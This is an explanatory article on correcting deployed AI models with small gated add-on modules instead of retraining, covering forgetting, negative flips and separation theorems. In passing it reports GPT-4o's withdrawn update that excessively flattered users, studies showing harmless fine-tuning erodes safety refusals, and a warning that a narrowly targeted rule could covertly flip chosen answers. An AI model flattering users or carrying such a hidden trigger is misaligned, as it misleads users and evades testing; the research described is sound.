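# Correcting and extending deployed AI models with small add-on modules instead of retraining

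## What is a corrector, and how does it differ from retraining?

A corrector is a small module that engineers attach to an AI model already in use. For each input, it either keeps the model's output or replaces it. The model, called the base model, does not change. Correctors are an alternative to retraining, in which developers continue training the model on new examples in the hope of fixing its mistakes. Alexander Gorban, Ivan Tyukin and other mathematicians around the University of Leicester have developed the idea since 2016, mostly for image recognition. They call the base model a "legacy AI system". Other researchers have since built related designs for sensor data and language models.

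### Networks, feature vectors and linear rules

Most base models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. The input enters as numbers (such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text), each layer multiplies and adds them using stored constants called weights, and the last layer produces an output such as a label or the next word. Training sets the weights. A program runs examples through the network, measures the error, shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of large language models, lists 1.6 trillion weights in 61 layers for the larger one. A network uses the same weights for many different inputs, so a change that corrects one answer can alter others. When new training causes a large loss of earlier abilities, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

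Each layer between input and output produces a list of numbers, called a feature vector, that serves as the network's internal description of the input. This list can be treated as a point in space. Two numbers fix a point on a map, and three fix a point in a room. A list of 7,168 numbers, the length used inside the bigger DeepSeek model, fixes a point in a space that nobody can picture, but the formulas for distances and angles are the same. "High-dimensional" means that the list is long, but the data may vary in far fewer directions than the list has numbers. *Blessing of dimensionality* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2018) cites a dataset of 62 items, each with about 520,000 coordinates, that really varied in only four or five directions. The number of such directions is called the intrinsic dimension.

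The simplest way to sort such points into two groups is a linear rule. It multiplies each number xᵢ in the feature vector by a coefficient wᵢ, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold t, that is, if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t. The boundary between firing and not firing is a straight line when there are two features and a flat surface when there are thousands. A single artificial neuron computes this same sum, so a linear rule needs very little computation compared with the network that supplies its input.

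### The elementary corrector

*One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban, Burton and colleagues, 2016) describes the original scheme. While the base model runs, the engineer records its inputs, internal signals and outputs, and combines the relevant ones into one vector per case. A person or another system marks which cases were errors. The task is then to separate the marked cases from the rest and change how the AI system responds to them.

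*High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest description of a corrector. Its "elementary corrector" has two parts, a gate and a replacement rule. The gate is a yes-or-no classifier that separates situations with a high risk of error from normal operation. When the gate detects a high-risk situation, the replacement rule supplies a new output, along with a warning signal. The gate works in much the same way whatever the base model does, but the replacement rule depends on the application.

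*High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2020) describes a corrector for a pedestrian detector. The base model is a network that labels small image patches as "pedestrian" or "not a pedestrian", and it sometimes reports a pedestrian where there is none. For each patch, the network's second-to-last layer produces a feature vector of 4,096 numbers. The corrector computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a compressed version of that vector. If the sum passes a threshold, the corrector withdraws the detection; otherwise it keeps the base model's label. The replacement rule needs little design here because there is only one other label.

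With more than two possible answers, knowing that an output is wrong does not reveal the right one. Several kinds of replacement rule deal with this:

- The corrector can abstain. Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, build correctors that only approve or reject the base model's answer, and a rejection can go to a person.
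- It can assign a category missing from the base model's training. Lebedev, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2025), in *Error Correction in Multiclass Image Classification of Facial Emotion on Unbalanced Samples*, trained a network on six facial emotions and used a corrector to add the seventh.
- It can fetch the answer from outside. In the system of Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, a program looks up the chemical facts that a language model states. When a fact disagrees with the database, the program hands the reference value back and the model writes its answer again. Among the molecular formulas the models committed to, the share of wrong ones fell from 22% to 4%.

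What should a corrector be like for any of this to be worth doing? Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin (2018), in *Augmented Artificial Intelligence*, give four requirements:

- It should be simple.
- It should leave the base model's existing skills intact.
- Building it should be fast and need no iterative training.
- It should allow fixes for new mistakes without undoing the old ones.

The researchers prefer the Fisher discriminant because of the third requirement. It is a linear rule whose coefficients can be calculated in one step from the means and covariances of the two groups. To meet the fourth requirement, they propose a cascade, in which the engineer treats the base model and its corrector as a new base model and can attach another corrector to it. However, Gorban and colleagues concede in their 2020 review that if a system makes too many mistakes, its correctors could conflict, and retraining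 then becomes necessary.

The 2016 list was slightly different and included a requirement worth keeping, that a corrector should be able to generalise. A gate that opens only on the exact cases in its training set would meet all four of the later requirements but be of little use, because the next error will be a slightly different image. These requirements do not show that such modules exist. The stochastic separation theorems give geometric conditions under which a single linear rule can pick out errors without catching correct answers.

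### What retraining costs and what it offers

Gorban and colleagues argued in a 2021 paper that retraining a deployed model is expensive and risky. Preserving the model's old skills requires all the original training data, which the operator may not have, and each repair takes substantial computation. Retraining can also introduce new errors. There is no guarantee that the old skills will survive, and nobody knows the probability of damage beforehand.

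A corrector does not necessarily give a better result than retraining. It can only use information in the base model's signals, which may not include a distinction the network never learned to represent. In the emotion experiment, Lebedev and colleagues report that their corrector recovered 77% of happy faces when the network had never trained on happiness, against 90% for a network trained on all seven emotions. For sad faces, the figures were 24% and 78%. They say that correction was less effective than complete retraining, but defend it because it takes far less computation.

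### Why a closed gate preserves the base model

The main attraction of a gated corrector is an argument about its structure, and it needs no statistics. Write f(x) for the base model's output on input x, g(x) for the gate (0 for closed, 1 for open) and r(x) for the replacement. The combined system h is then:

- h(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 0
- h(x) = r(x) if g(x) = 1

When the gate stays closed, the output is exactly the base model's, so a correct answer can go wrong only if the gate opens on it. Opening on an input that the base model handles correctly is a false alarm. The share of correct answers lost can therefore never exceed the false-alarm rate, and it may be lower because the replacement can also be right. This holds for any gate, however it was built. Engineers can also reverse the change by removing the module, which restores the original system.

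The argument shows where the damage can occur, but not how much there will be. It applies equally to a gate that opens on half of all inputs and one that opens on one in a thousand. It also covers only correct answers. When the gate opens on an error, the replacement may be a worse error, such as a confident wrong diagnosis in place of a vague one. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and an altered word becomes part of the input for everything after it. If the gate acts on single words, one opening can change the rest of the answer, even if the gate never opens again.

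Many add-on modules have no gate. These always-on modules change the computation on every input, so their output isn't guaranteed to match the base model's on any set of inputs. Keeping the base model's weights fixed doesn't provide that guarantee, though people sometimes assume it does. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (Kishore, 2026) provides a clear counterexample in a small study comparing two always-on modules on Google's Gemma 4 E2B, a language model with feature vectors of 1,536 numbers. One module adjusts the scores of all possible next words just before the model picks one. Its "gate" is a single multiplier with the same value for every input, so it never closes. The other is LoRA, a common technique that adds small trainable matrices alongside the weights inside many layers. Both leave the original weights unchanged.

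On a 60-question exam, whose questions all appeared in the training data, the model answered 7 correctly on its own, 32 with the output-level module and 50 with LoRA. Kishore then used 200 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to check abilities that the modules were supposed to leave unchanged. The model scored 62.5% both with and without the output-level module, but only 32% with LoRA. Kishore attributes the output-level module's result to the fact that a frozen model has nothing to forget. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the model was also frozen under LoRA. An always-on module may well prove harmless in tests, as one of these did, but a 200-question test that is large enough to detect a thirty-point drop may easily miss a two-point one.

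A more direct test of the gate's value is to compare the same replacement rule with and without it. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities*, using models that had lost part of their input, such as the sound of a video. On a 29-way audio-visual recognition task, the correction raised accuracy by 8.4 points both with and without the gate, but the gate reduced the share of inputs made noticeably worse from 30% to 18%. On a sentiment task, the gate reduced the improvement from 6.7 points to 5.1 and the share made worse from 33% to 11%. "Worse" refers to the loss, a score that also penalises a drop in confidence, so these percentages include many cases where the final label stayed correct.

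### Retention, harm and gain

For answers that are either right or wrong, Lebedev and colleagues define three measures. Retention is the share of the base model's correct answers that stay correct after the corrector is applied. Harm is the share of those correct answers that the corrector makes wrong, so retention and harm add up to 100%. Gain is the share of the base model's wrong answers that the corrector fixes.

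Suppose a base model answers 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly. A corrector fixes 40 of the 100 errors and spoils 9 of the correct answers.

| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 931 | 69 | 1,000 |

Retention is 891/900, or 99%. Harm is 9/900, or 1%, and gain is 40/100, or 40%. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93.1%.

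Gain and harm each depend on both the gate and the replacement rule, as Polat and colleagues make explicit. Gain is the share of errors that the gate flags, multiplied by the share of those flagged errors that the replacement corrects. Harm is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the share of false alarms in which the replacement is wrong. The 40% gain above could come from a gate that catches 50 of the 100 errors and a replacement rule that corrects 40 of those 50. The 1% harm could come from 12 false alarms, 9 of which replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In their chemistry system, the replacement rule fixed 80% to 97% of flagged errors, depending on the type of claim, while the gate caught between 19% and 94% of errors. Nearly all the variation in benefit came from detection, so a better replacement rule would have helped very little.

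Whether a corrector with a gain of 40% and a harm of 1% improves the system depends on the base model's accuracy, because gain applies only to errors and harm only to correct answers. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives that a corrector helps only when gain exceeds harm × p/(1 − p), where p is the base model's accuracy. False alarms therefore have to be rarer when the base model is better. At 90% accuracy the multiplier p/(1 − p) is 9, so the corrector in the example needs a gain above 9%, which it easily exceeds. At 99% accuracy the multiplier is 99, and over 10,000 inputs a corrector with the same two rates would fix 40 errors but spoil 99 correct answers.

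Accuracy before and after correction is therefore not enough to judge a corrector. Reitich illustrates this with published results for GPT-4, which got 191 of 200 arithmetic word problems right at first and 183 after reviewing its own answers. The review could have spoiled 8 correct answers and fixed none, or spoiled 17 and fixed all 9 errors. These cases would call for different improvements, and telling them apart requires a record of each answer before and after the review.

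A corrector can also do more harm in some categories than the average shows. When Lebedev and colleagues used their corrector to add happiness, it spoiled an average of 4.8% of correct answers across the emotions, but 12.4% of those on sad faces.

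## What does a model lose when it is retrained?

A gated corrector can make a correct answer wrong only if its gate opens for that input. Retraining has no such limit because it changes weights that many inputs share. Even a model with only two weights can have this problem.

### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Suppose a model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its weights are (1, 1). For input A = (1, 1) it outputs 2, which is correct. For input B = (1, 0) it outputs 1, but the right answer is 3.

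Training on B changes each weight in proportion to the input number it multiplies. B's second number is zero, so training changes only w₁, stopping when the output for B reaches 3. The weights are then (3, 1), and the output for A is 4 instead of 2. Learning B made the answer to A wrong because both answers depend on w₁.

The size of the damage follows from a short calculation. Every training step moves the weights along B, so the total change is a multiple of B. The multiple that removes an error of size e is e/(B·B), where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. This changes the output for A by:

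- e × (A·B)/(B·B)

Here e is 2, and A·B and B·B are both 1, so the output for A shifts by 2. When A·B is zero, the two inputs are orthogonal (at right angles) and the output for A does not shift. For example, if B had been (1, −1), with the same target of 3, training would have ended at the weights (2.5, −0.5), and the output for A would still be 2.

The damage was avoidable even with the original B, because the weights (3, −1) give 3 for B and 2 for A. Training on A and B together finds these weights, but training on B alone never does, because B's error doesn't depend on w₂. No pair of weights can give both of these answers and also keep the model's answer of 1 for a third input, C = (0, 1). A is the sum of B and C, so the output for A has to be the sum of the other two outputs, which is 4 rather than 2.

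The formula is exact only for linear models. In large networks, how much the model loses also depends heavily on whether the new training includes the old data and whether the model has spare capacity.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one, then on 17 involving the number two. After one round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set properly. Adding internal units, changing the size of the training steps and freezing some weights did not solve the problem. It did not arise when the network learned both sets together. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff found similar losses in networks meant to model human recognition memory. The best-known remedy of the following decades is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017.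 It makes a weight harder to change the more that weight matters to old tasks.

### How much do language models forget?

Developers continue a language model's training in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, usually written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training is "on-policy" when it uses answers from the current version of the model.

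In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on one task, then tested it on the other tasks, plus a maths test and two safety tests. A larger model generated the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the two largest models.

| Model and training task | Supervised: trained task | Supervised: other tasks | Reinforcement: trained task | Reinforcement: other tasks |
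|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

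In five of the six supervised runs, the model lost more on the other tasks than it gained on its own.

Training in commercial practice appears to cause much less forgetting. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models' answers to each question on 12 public benchmarks before and after a given stage of training. Forgetting was low to moderate in most cases and worst in knowledge and culture, while improvements in maths and logic were often large. Larger models generally forgot less. They conclude that widely used training methods do less damage than would be expected from research on forgetting, which usually trains a model on a series of separate tasks. However, when an operator retrains a model to fix one defect, the training is closer to Chen and colleagues' narrow experiments than to a developer's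 broad training programme.

Knowledge benchmarks may also miss part of the loss. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 80 billion weights and found pronounced changes in robustness and default behaviour as well as in knowledge. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found that most of the decline in its experiments came from tasks where the model has to write something, such as code or a worked solution. Scores on multiple-choice tests stayed comparatively stable, so relying on them could understate the damage.

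### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed an explanation, since tested by other researchers in several ways, for why models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. They trained dozens of copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions or tool use, varying the training settings, and checked each copy on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning improved the new task while the old scores hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar new-task scores only with substantial losses elsewhere, most sharply in maths.

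Shenfeld and colleagues explain forgetting using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities p and q over the possible answers y, it is the sum of p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y)), which is zero when the two sets are identical. They found that forgetting depends on the divergence between the original and the retrained model's answers to questions from the *new* task, so developers can measure this divergence without any of the old data.

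The clearest evidence comes from a small network that sorts handwritten digits into even and odd. Any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even image, so many patterns of answers score 100%. The researchers first trained the network on digits and pictures of clothing, then continued with digits alone and measured how much worse it became on clothing. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

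An example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model. Suppose that for an image of a 4 the network answers "4" with probability 50%, "8" with 30% and some odd digit with 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers equally, so it can remove the odd answers and keep the ratio between "4" and "8", which gives 62.5% and 37.5%. This distribution is the closest to the original of all those that are never wrong, with a divergence of 0.22. Supervised fine-tuning on labels that are always "8" would also score 100%, but with a divergence of 1.20.

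Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a standard form of reinforcement learning converges to the perfect solution closest to the original model. Their theorem, like the example, measures divergence from the new model to the old, while their forgetting law measures it from the old to the new. In the digit experiment, the theorem's direction predicted forgetting almost as well as the law's, accounting for 93% of the variation. Supervised fine-tuning on labels computed to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that forgetting depends on the answers a model learns from and not on the algorithm.

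Later work supports on-policy training as a way to reduce forgetting more strongly than it supports KL divergence as the explanation. Chen and colleagues also trace reinforcement learning's advantage to on-policy answers. In their experiments, removing the penalty that usually keeps reinforcement learning close to the original model made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. The link between divergence and forgetting also did not always hold. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a counterexample in which the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old ability even though it moved further in KL divergence. The researchers suggest that the model's outputs changed while much of the underlying computation survived.

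How much a model forgets also depends on where the example answers come from. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned two models on answers written by Qwen3-32B. A 12-billion-weight Gemma model forgot across a much broader range of tests than a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, whose own style was presumably closer to the examples. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test that was not part of the training, the fine-tuned Qwen3 model even outscored the models trained by reinforcement learning.

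Joshi and colleagues raise the most serious challenge, arguing that researchers have blamed supervised fine-tuning for the effects of badly chosen settings. They repeated Chen and colleagues' worst case, in which Llama learned general knowledge, with a lower learning rate (smaller training steps) and smaller batches of examples. Supervised fine-tuning then matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no loss elsewhere. In a tool-use experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, giving up 1.03 points on the new task preserved 9.27 points on older abilities.

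They also compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model is given the example answer and guides the model's own attempt. They tuned both methods to maximize the sum of new-task improvement and retained ability. On science questions, supervised fine-tuning gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. The methods were also close on tool use. On questions from the American bar exam, supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates.

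This weakens the claim that supervised fine-tuning inevitably causes forgetting but doesn't settle the question, because Shenfeld and colleagues had also varied their settings and still found a gap, and Joshi and colleagues did not repeat those experiments. The result is also consistent with the KL explanation, since a gentler supervised run may end up closer to the original model. It shows more clearly the risk of choosing settings by new-task score alone, as developers often do. When Joshi and colleagues did this for science, supervised fine-tuning gained another 2.2 points on the new task but lost another 7.1 on older abilities.

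### Harmless training data can weaken safety

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can weaken this behaviour even if none of the new examples is harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two ordinary collections of questions and answers, using versions with no safety-related questions. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests before and after fine-tuning. The share of requests fulfilled rose substantially for both models with both collections.

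They trained with LoRA, so the original weights stayed frozen, as in Kishore's experiment on Gemma. After four rounds of training on identical data, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but the files it links to are the versions released before instruction tuning, so it isn't clear how much safety training the models had to lose. But Fraser and colleagues also cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who found the same kind of damage in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, both of which had been through safety training.

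The Llama model lost far less when it trained on its own answers to the same questions. The fine-tuning procedure was the same, so most of the damage must have come from the new answers. This fits the on-policy training results.

Several papers try to explain why fine-tuning weakens safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that refusals depend on a mechanism near the model's output that redirects harmful requests, and that harmless fine-tuning disrupts it. This would explain why safety is easy to break but possible to recover. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights during harmless fine-tuning and found that they drifted further and further in directions associated with dangerous behaviour. It estimates each training example's risk from its contribution to this drift. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links the loss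 to KL divergence from the original model. After fine-tuning on school maths, safety and helpfulness scores fell as the divergence grew, though larger models lost less.

### Negative flips and faulty rewards

A new version of a model can get inputs wrong that the old version got right, even if it has forgotten nothing. Researchers call these errors negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, introduced the term and defines the negative flip rate as the share of *all* inputs that go from right to wrong. Other researchers divide by the number of inputs the old version got right, which makes the rate the same quantity as a corrector's harm.

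Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the second definition. They examined five real updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro rose by 2.1 points, but the new model gave wrong answers to 365 of the 1,245 questions the old one had answered correctly, or 29%. Across the five updates, this share was between 25% and 29%. On school maths problems, it ranged from 3% to 24%. The extreme case was a harder maths test, on which one Mistral update improved accuracy by 1.8 points but lost 55% of the old correct answers.

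These losses can also occur between separately trained models. Qwen 3 cannot simply be Qwen 2.5 with further training, because its feature vectors have 4,096 numbers rather than 3,584. Two separately trained models of similar accuracy will succeed on partly different questions. *MUSCLE* (2024) found the most negative flips where the new version was only slightly better than the old, with rates above 60% in some cases.

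Some flips are also just luck. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, it will sometimes guess right before an update and wrong after it. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of all questions that flip in this way as:

- (1 − a) × (1 − b)/(k − 1)

where a and b are the accuracies before and after, and k is the number of options per question. For Qwen's update on GPQA, a four-option science test on which both models were not far above chance, this predicts that 43% of the old correct answers would flip. Sheng and Lu observed 41.5%, so guessing could account for all of it. On MMLU-Pro, with ten options, guessing would explain only about 9 of the 29 percentage points.

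According to *FlipGuard* (2024), researchers studying catastrophic forgetting measure knowledge the model acquired before the new training, while those studying negative flips compare its performance on the same task before and after an update. The two problems can overlap, since continued training that damages an old ability also produces negative flips on tests of that ability.

An update can also make behaviour worse because the training rewarded the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. OpenAI said that new reward signals, including one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Protecting the model's old knowledge would not have removed that cause. The developer has to change the reward or, as OpenAI did in the meantime,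 restore the previous version.

Keeping the old version can help with negative flips as well. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of inputs with the highest estimated risk back to the old model, which then acts as the replacement rule of a gated corrector. In one test on maths problems, the gate caught 40% of the flips. But the old model also gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right, and sending inputs back gave a clear net improvement, of 1.8 points, for only one of the three updates they tried. No single signal for opening the gate worked best across tasks and updates.

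### Retraining with less forgetting

As the two-weight model suggests, the simplest remedy is to train on A as well as B, which researchers call replay. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses the effect of replay in a simplified model that produces an old behaviour with probability β and a new one with probability 1 − β. Under supervised training on new examples alone, the best β is zero, even though the model could represent the old behaviour perfectly. If a fraction λ of the examples are old, the best β equals λ.

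Replay seems to require the original training data, and Gorban and colleagues' case against retraining relied partly on the fact that operators often don't have them. For language models this objection has lost much of its force. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, let the original model write the replay data itself. They then train on:

- total loss = loss on the new task + c × loss on the replay data

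where c sets the strength of the protection. The replay loss can be the ordinary error in predicting the next word of the replayed text. Alternatively, it can be the KL divergence between the original and the new model's predictions on that text, which penalises any change in the outputs.

In their smallest experiment, a model with 2 million weights learned four tasks in sequence, including addition and sorting digits. Without replay, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. With self-generated replay, it forgot nothing. They then taught a Llama model with 1 billion weights to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. To obtain replay data, they gave the model only the marker that opens a text, and it generated passages resembling its original training data. The KL penalty almost eliminated the losses on three knowledge tests. Replaying another model's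 training data with the ordinary next-word loss instead of this penalty caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because the model then had a second new body of text to learn.

Replay requires more computation at each training step. In most of these experiments, the model processed a second batch of text at every step, and the KL version also needs the original model's predictions. The largest model tested had 1 billion weights. Self-generated replay requires a model that can produce realistic inputs, which an ordinary image classifier cannot do.

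Elastic weight consolidation uses an importance score for each weight, computed beforehand, so it needs no old data during the new training. The two-weight model shows a weakness in its usual form. The answer to A depends equally on both weights, so they receive the same score. The penalty then favours the weights that answer B correctly with the smallest total change, which are again (3, 1). It can protect A only by leaving B partly unlearned, although (3, −1) would answer both correctly. Penalising changes in the output for A would lead directly to (3, −1). This is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment, in which weight changes scaled by importance accounted for only 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for changes in the outputs.

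Smaller training steps are the easiest remedy to apply. They make no difference in the two-weight model, where every path along B ends at (3, 1), so their benefit must come from the non-linearity of real networks. Marek and colleagues found that smaller steps reduce forgetting, but that halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed. With replay, the model could learn quickly at a high learning rate without much forgetting.

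Finding good settings also takes work. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the new-task training, such as how far the weights had moved, but none distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones. Developers therefore have to test old abilities for each setting they try. A simple search reduced the number of settings to test from 21 to 4. It found the best setting for two of the three tasks and came within 2.72 points of the best on the third.

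Another option is on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own answers. Reinforcement learning does this by generating new answers at every step, but Chen and colleagues found a method that needs less computation. The model writes a fresh set of answers at the start of each pass through the training questions and learns from the correct ones. This matched the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning with little or no forgetting. A single set of answers from the original model was not enough to achieve this. The method only works if the model sometimes gets the answer right, so it is less suitable for teaching something entirely new.

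To reduce negative flips, *MUSCLE* trains an adapter that keeps a new model version compatible with the old one. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter cut the negative flip rate of about 10% by two-fifths while mostly preserving the accuracy gain.

None of these methods can create capacity that a model doesn't have. Marek and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 6 million weights on English, one on 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per weight and the other on 17,000, and then taught both Spanish with a KL penalty. The lightly trained copy learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained copy could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other, however strong the penalty, much as the two-weight model cannot answer A, B and C together. This matters for deployed systems because developers often train small models for far longer than is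 efficient for learning alone, since small models cost less to run. Marek and colleagues cite examples trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight.

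## Why can one linear rule single out an error in a high-dimensional space?

A corrector avoids the losses of retraining only if its gate can tell errors from correct answers. The simplest gate is a linear rule, which would usually fail with only two features. A straight line can separate one point from the rest of a set only if that point is at the set's edge, and most points are inside. But in a hundred dimensions, almost every point in a random set is at the edge, even if the set has billions of points. The stochastic separation theorems make this precise, and the main one has a short proof that uses only the formula for a ball and the way volume depends on dimension.

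### Where the rule fails

Let x be the feature vector of an error and y the feature vector of an input that the base model handled correctly. Place the origin at the mean of the data, and suppose that every point lies within distance 1 of it, in what mathematicians call the unit ball. The rule gives any point z the score x·z, with the dot as in the two-weight model. The error's own score is x·x, the square of its distance from the origin. The gate opens when a score exceeds a fraction α of x·x, with α between 1/2 and 1. It therefore opens on x, and it stays closed on y if:

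- x·y ≤ α(x·x)

If α = 0.8, an error at (0.6, 0) scores 0.36, so the threshold is 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288. A correct case at (0.4, 0.7) scores 0.24 and leaves the gate closed. A correct case at (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.30 and causes a false alarm.

Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, turn the question round. They fix y and look for all the positions of x at which the rule fails. Failure means that x·y > α(x·x), or x·x − (x·y)/α < 0. Adding (y·y)/(4α²) to both sides turns the left side into a square:

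- ‖x − y/(2α)‖² < ‖y‖²/(4α²)

The double bars stand for length. The formula describes the inside of a ball with centre y/(2α) and radius ‖y‖/(2α). The rule fails exactly when x lies in this "excluded" ball. Since ‖y‖ is at most 1, the radius is at most 1/(2α), which is 0.625 for α = 0.8.

### Why high dimension makes failure rare

A ball with a radius of 0.625 takes up a smaller share of a ball with a radius of 1 as the number of dimensions grows. It has 39% of the area in two dimensions and 24% of the volume in three. Each further dimension multiplies the share by 0.625, so it falls to 0.9% in ten dimensions and to a fraction of about 4 × 10⁻²¹ in a hundred.

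Suppose that x is equally likely to lie anywhere in the unit ball. Its chance of landing in the excluded ball of one particular y is then at most (1/(2α))ⁿ, where n is the dimension. A whole set Y of correct cases produces one excluded ball per case. These balls may overlap, but they cannot cover more than the sum of their volumes. Writing |Y| for the number of cases gives the central result:

- chance of a false alarm anywhere in Y ≤ |Y| × (1/(2α))ⁿ

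For a 99% chance of success, the right side must stay below 0.01, so there can be up to 0.01 × (2α)ⁿ correct cases. With α = 0.8, that is about 121 cases in dimension 20 and 2.6 × 10¹⁸ in dimension 100. The table gives the limit for other values.

| Dimension | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 120 | 10,485 |
| 50 | 91 | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 828,180 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

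At α = 1 the boundary passes through the error x, so a slightly different version of the same input could fall on the wrong side. A smaller α moves the boundary away from x and lets the gate open on near copies, but it also enlarges the excluded balls and reduces the allowance.

The proof requires x to be independent of the points in Y but assumes nothing about how those points are arranged. They can form clumps, depend on one another, and include inputs that the model has not yet received. Only x has to be random, and its distribution need not be uniform, as long as x rarely falls into regions of tiny volume. Gorban and colleagues therefore let the probability density of x exceed the uniform density by a factor of up to C/rⁿ, where C is a constant and r lies between 1/(2α) and 1. The allowance then becomes 0.01 × (2αr)ⁿ/C.

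*General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin, 2020) gives figures for α = 0.8, r = 0.75 and C = 1. In dimension n = 100, the rule separates x from 828,180 points with 99% probability, even if the density reaches 3.1 × 10¹² times the uniform density. Here n must be the intrinsic dimension of the data, not the length of the feature vector.

The theorem limits false alarms, and therefore harm, but it does not guarantee any benefit beyond catching the one error used to build the gate. The same bound applies to an unrelated error, so the gate will almost certainly stay closed for it. A gate built from one example can catch that error and close variants of it, but it can catch a whole family of errors only if their feature vectors lie in a similar direction.

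Grechuk and colleagues warn that the ability to correct an AI system also makes it possible to attack it. A rule that activates on one chosen input and almost no others could replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and ordinary tests would probably miss it.

### The earlier proof with spherical caps

Gorban and colleagues used a different argument in their 2016 paper. Both the error and the correct cases are random points in the unit ball there, and the calculation has three steps, shown here for dimension 50:

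1. The points within distance 0.8 of the origin fill 0.8⁵⁰ of the ball, or about 0.0014%. The error x is therefore almost certain to lie farther out.
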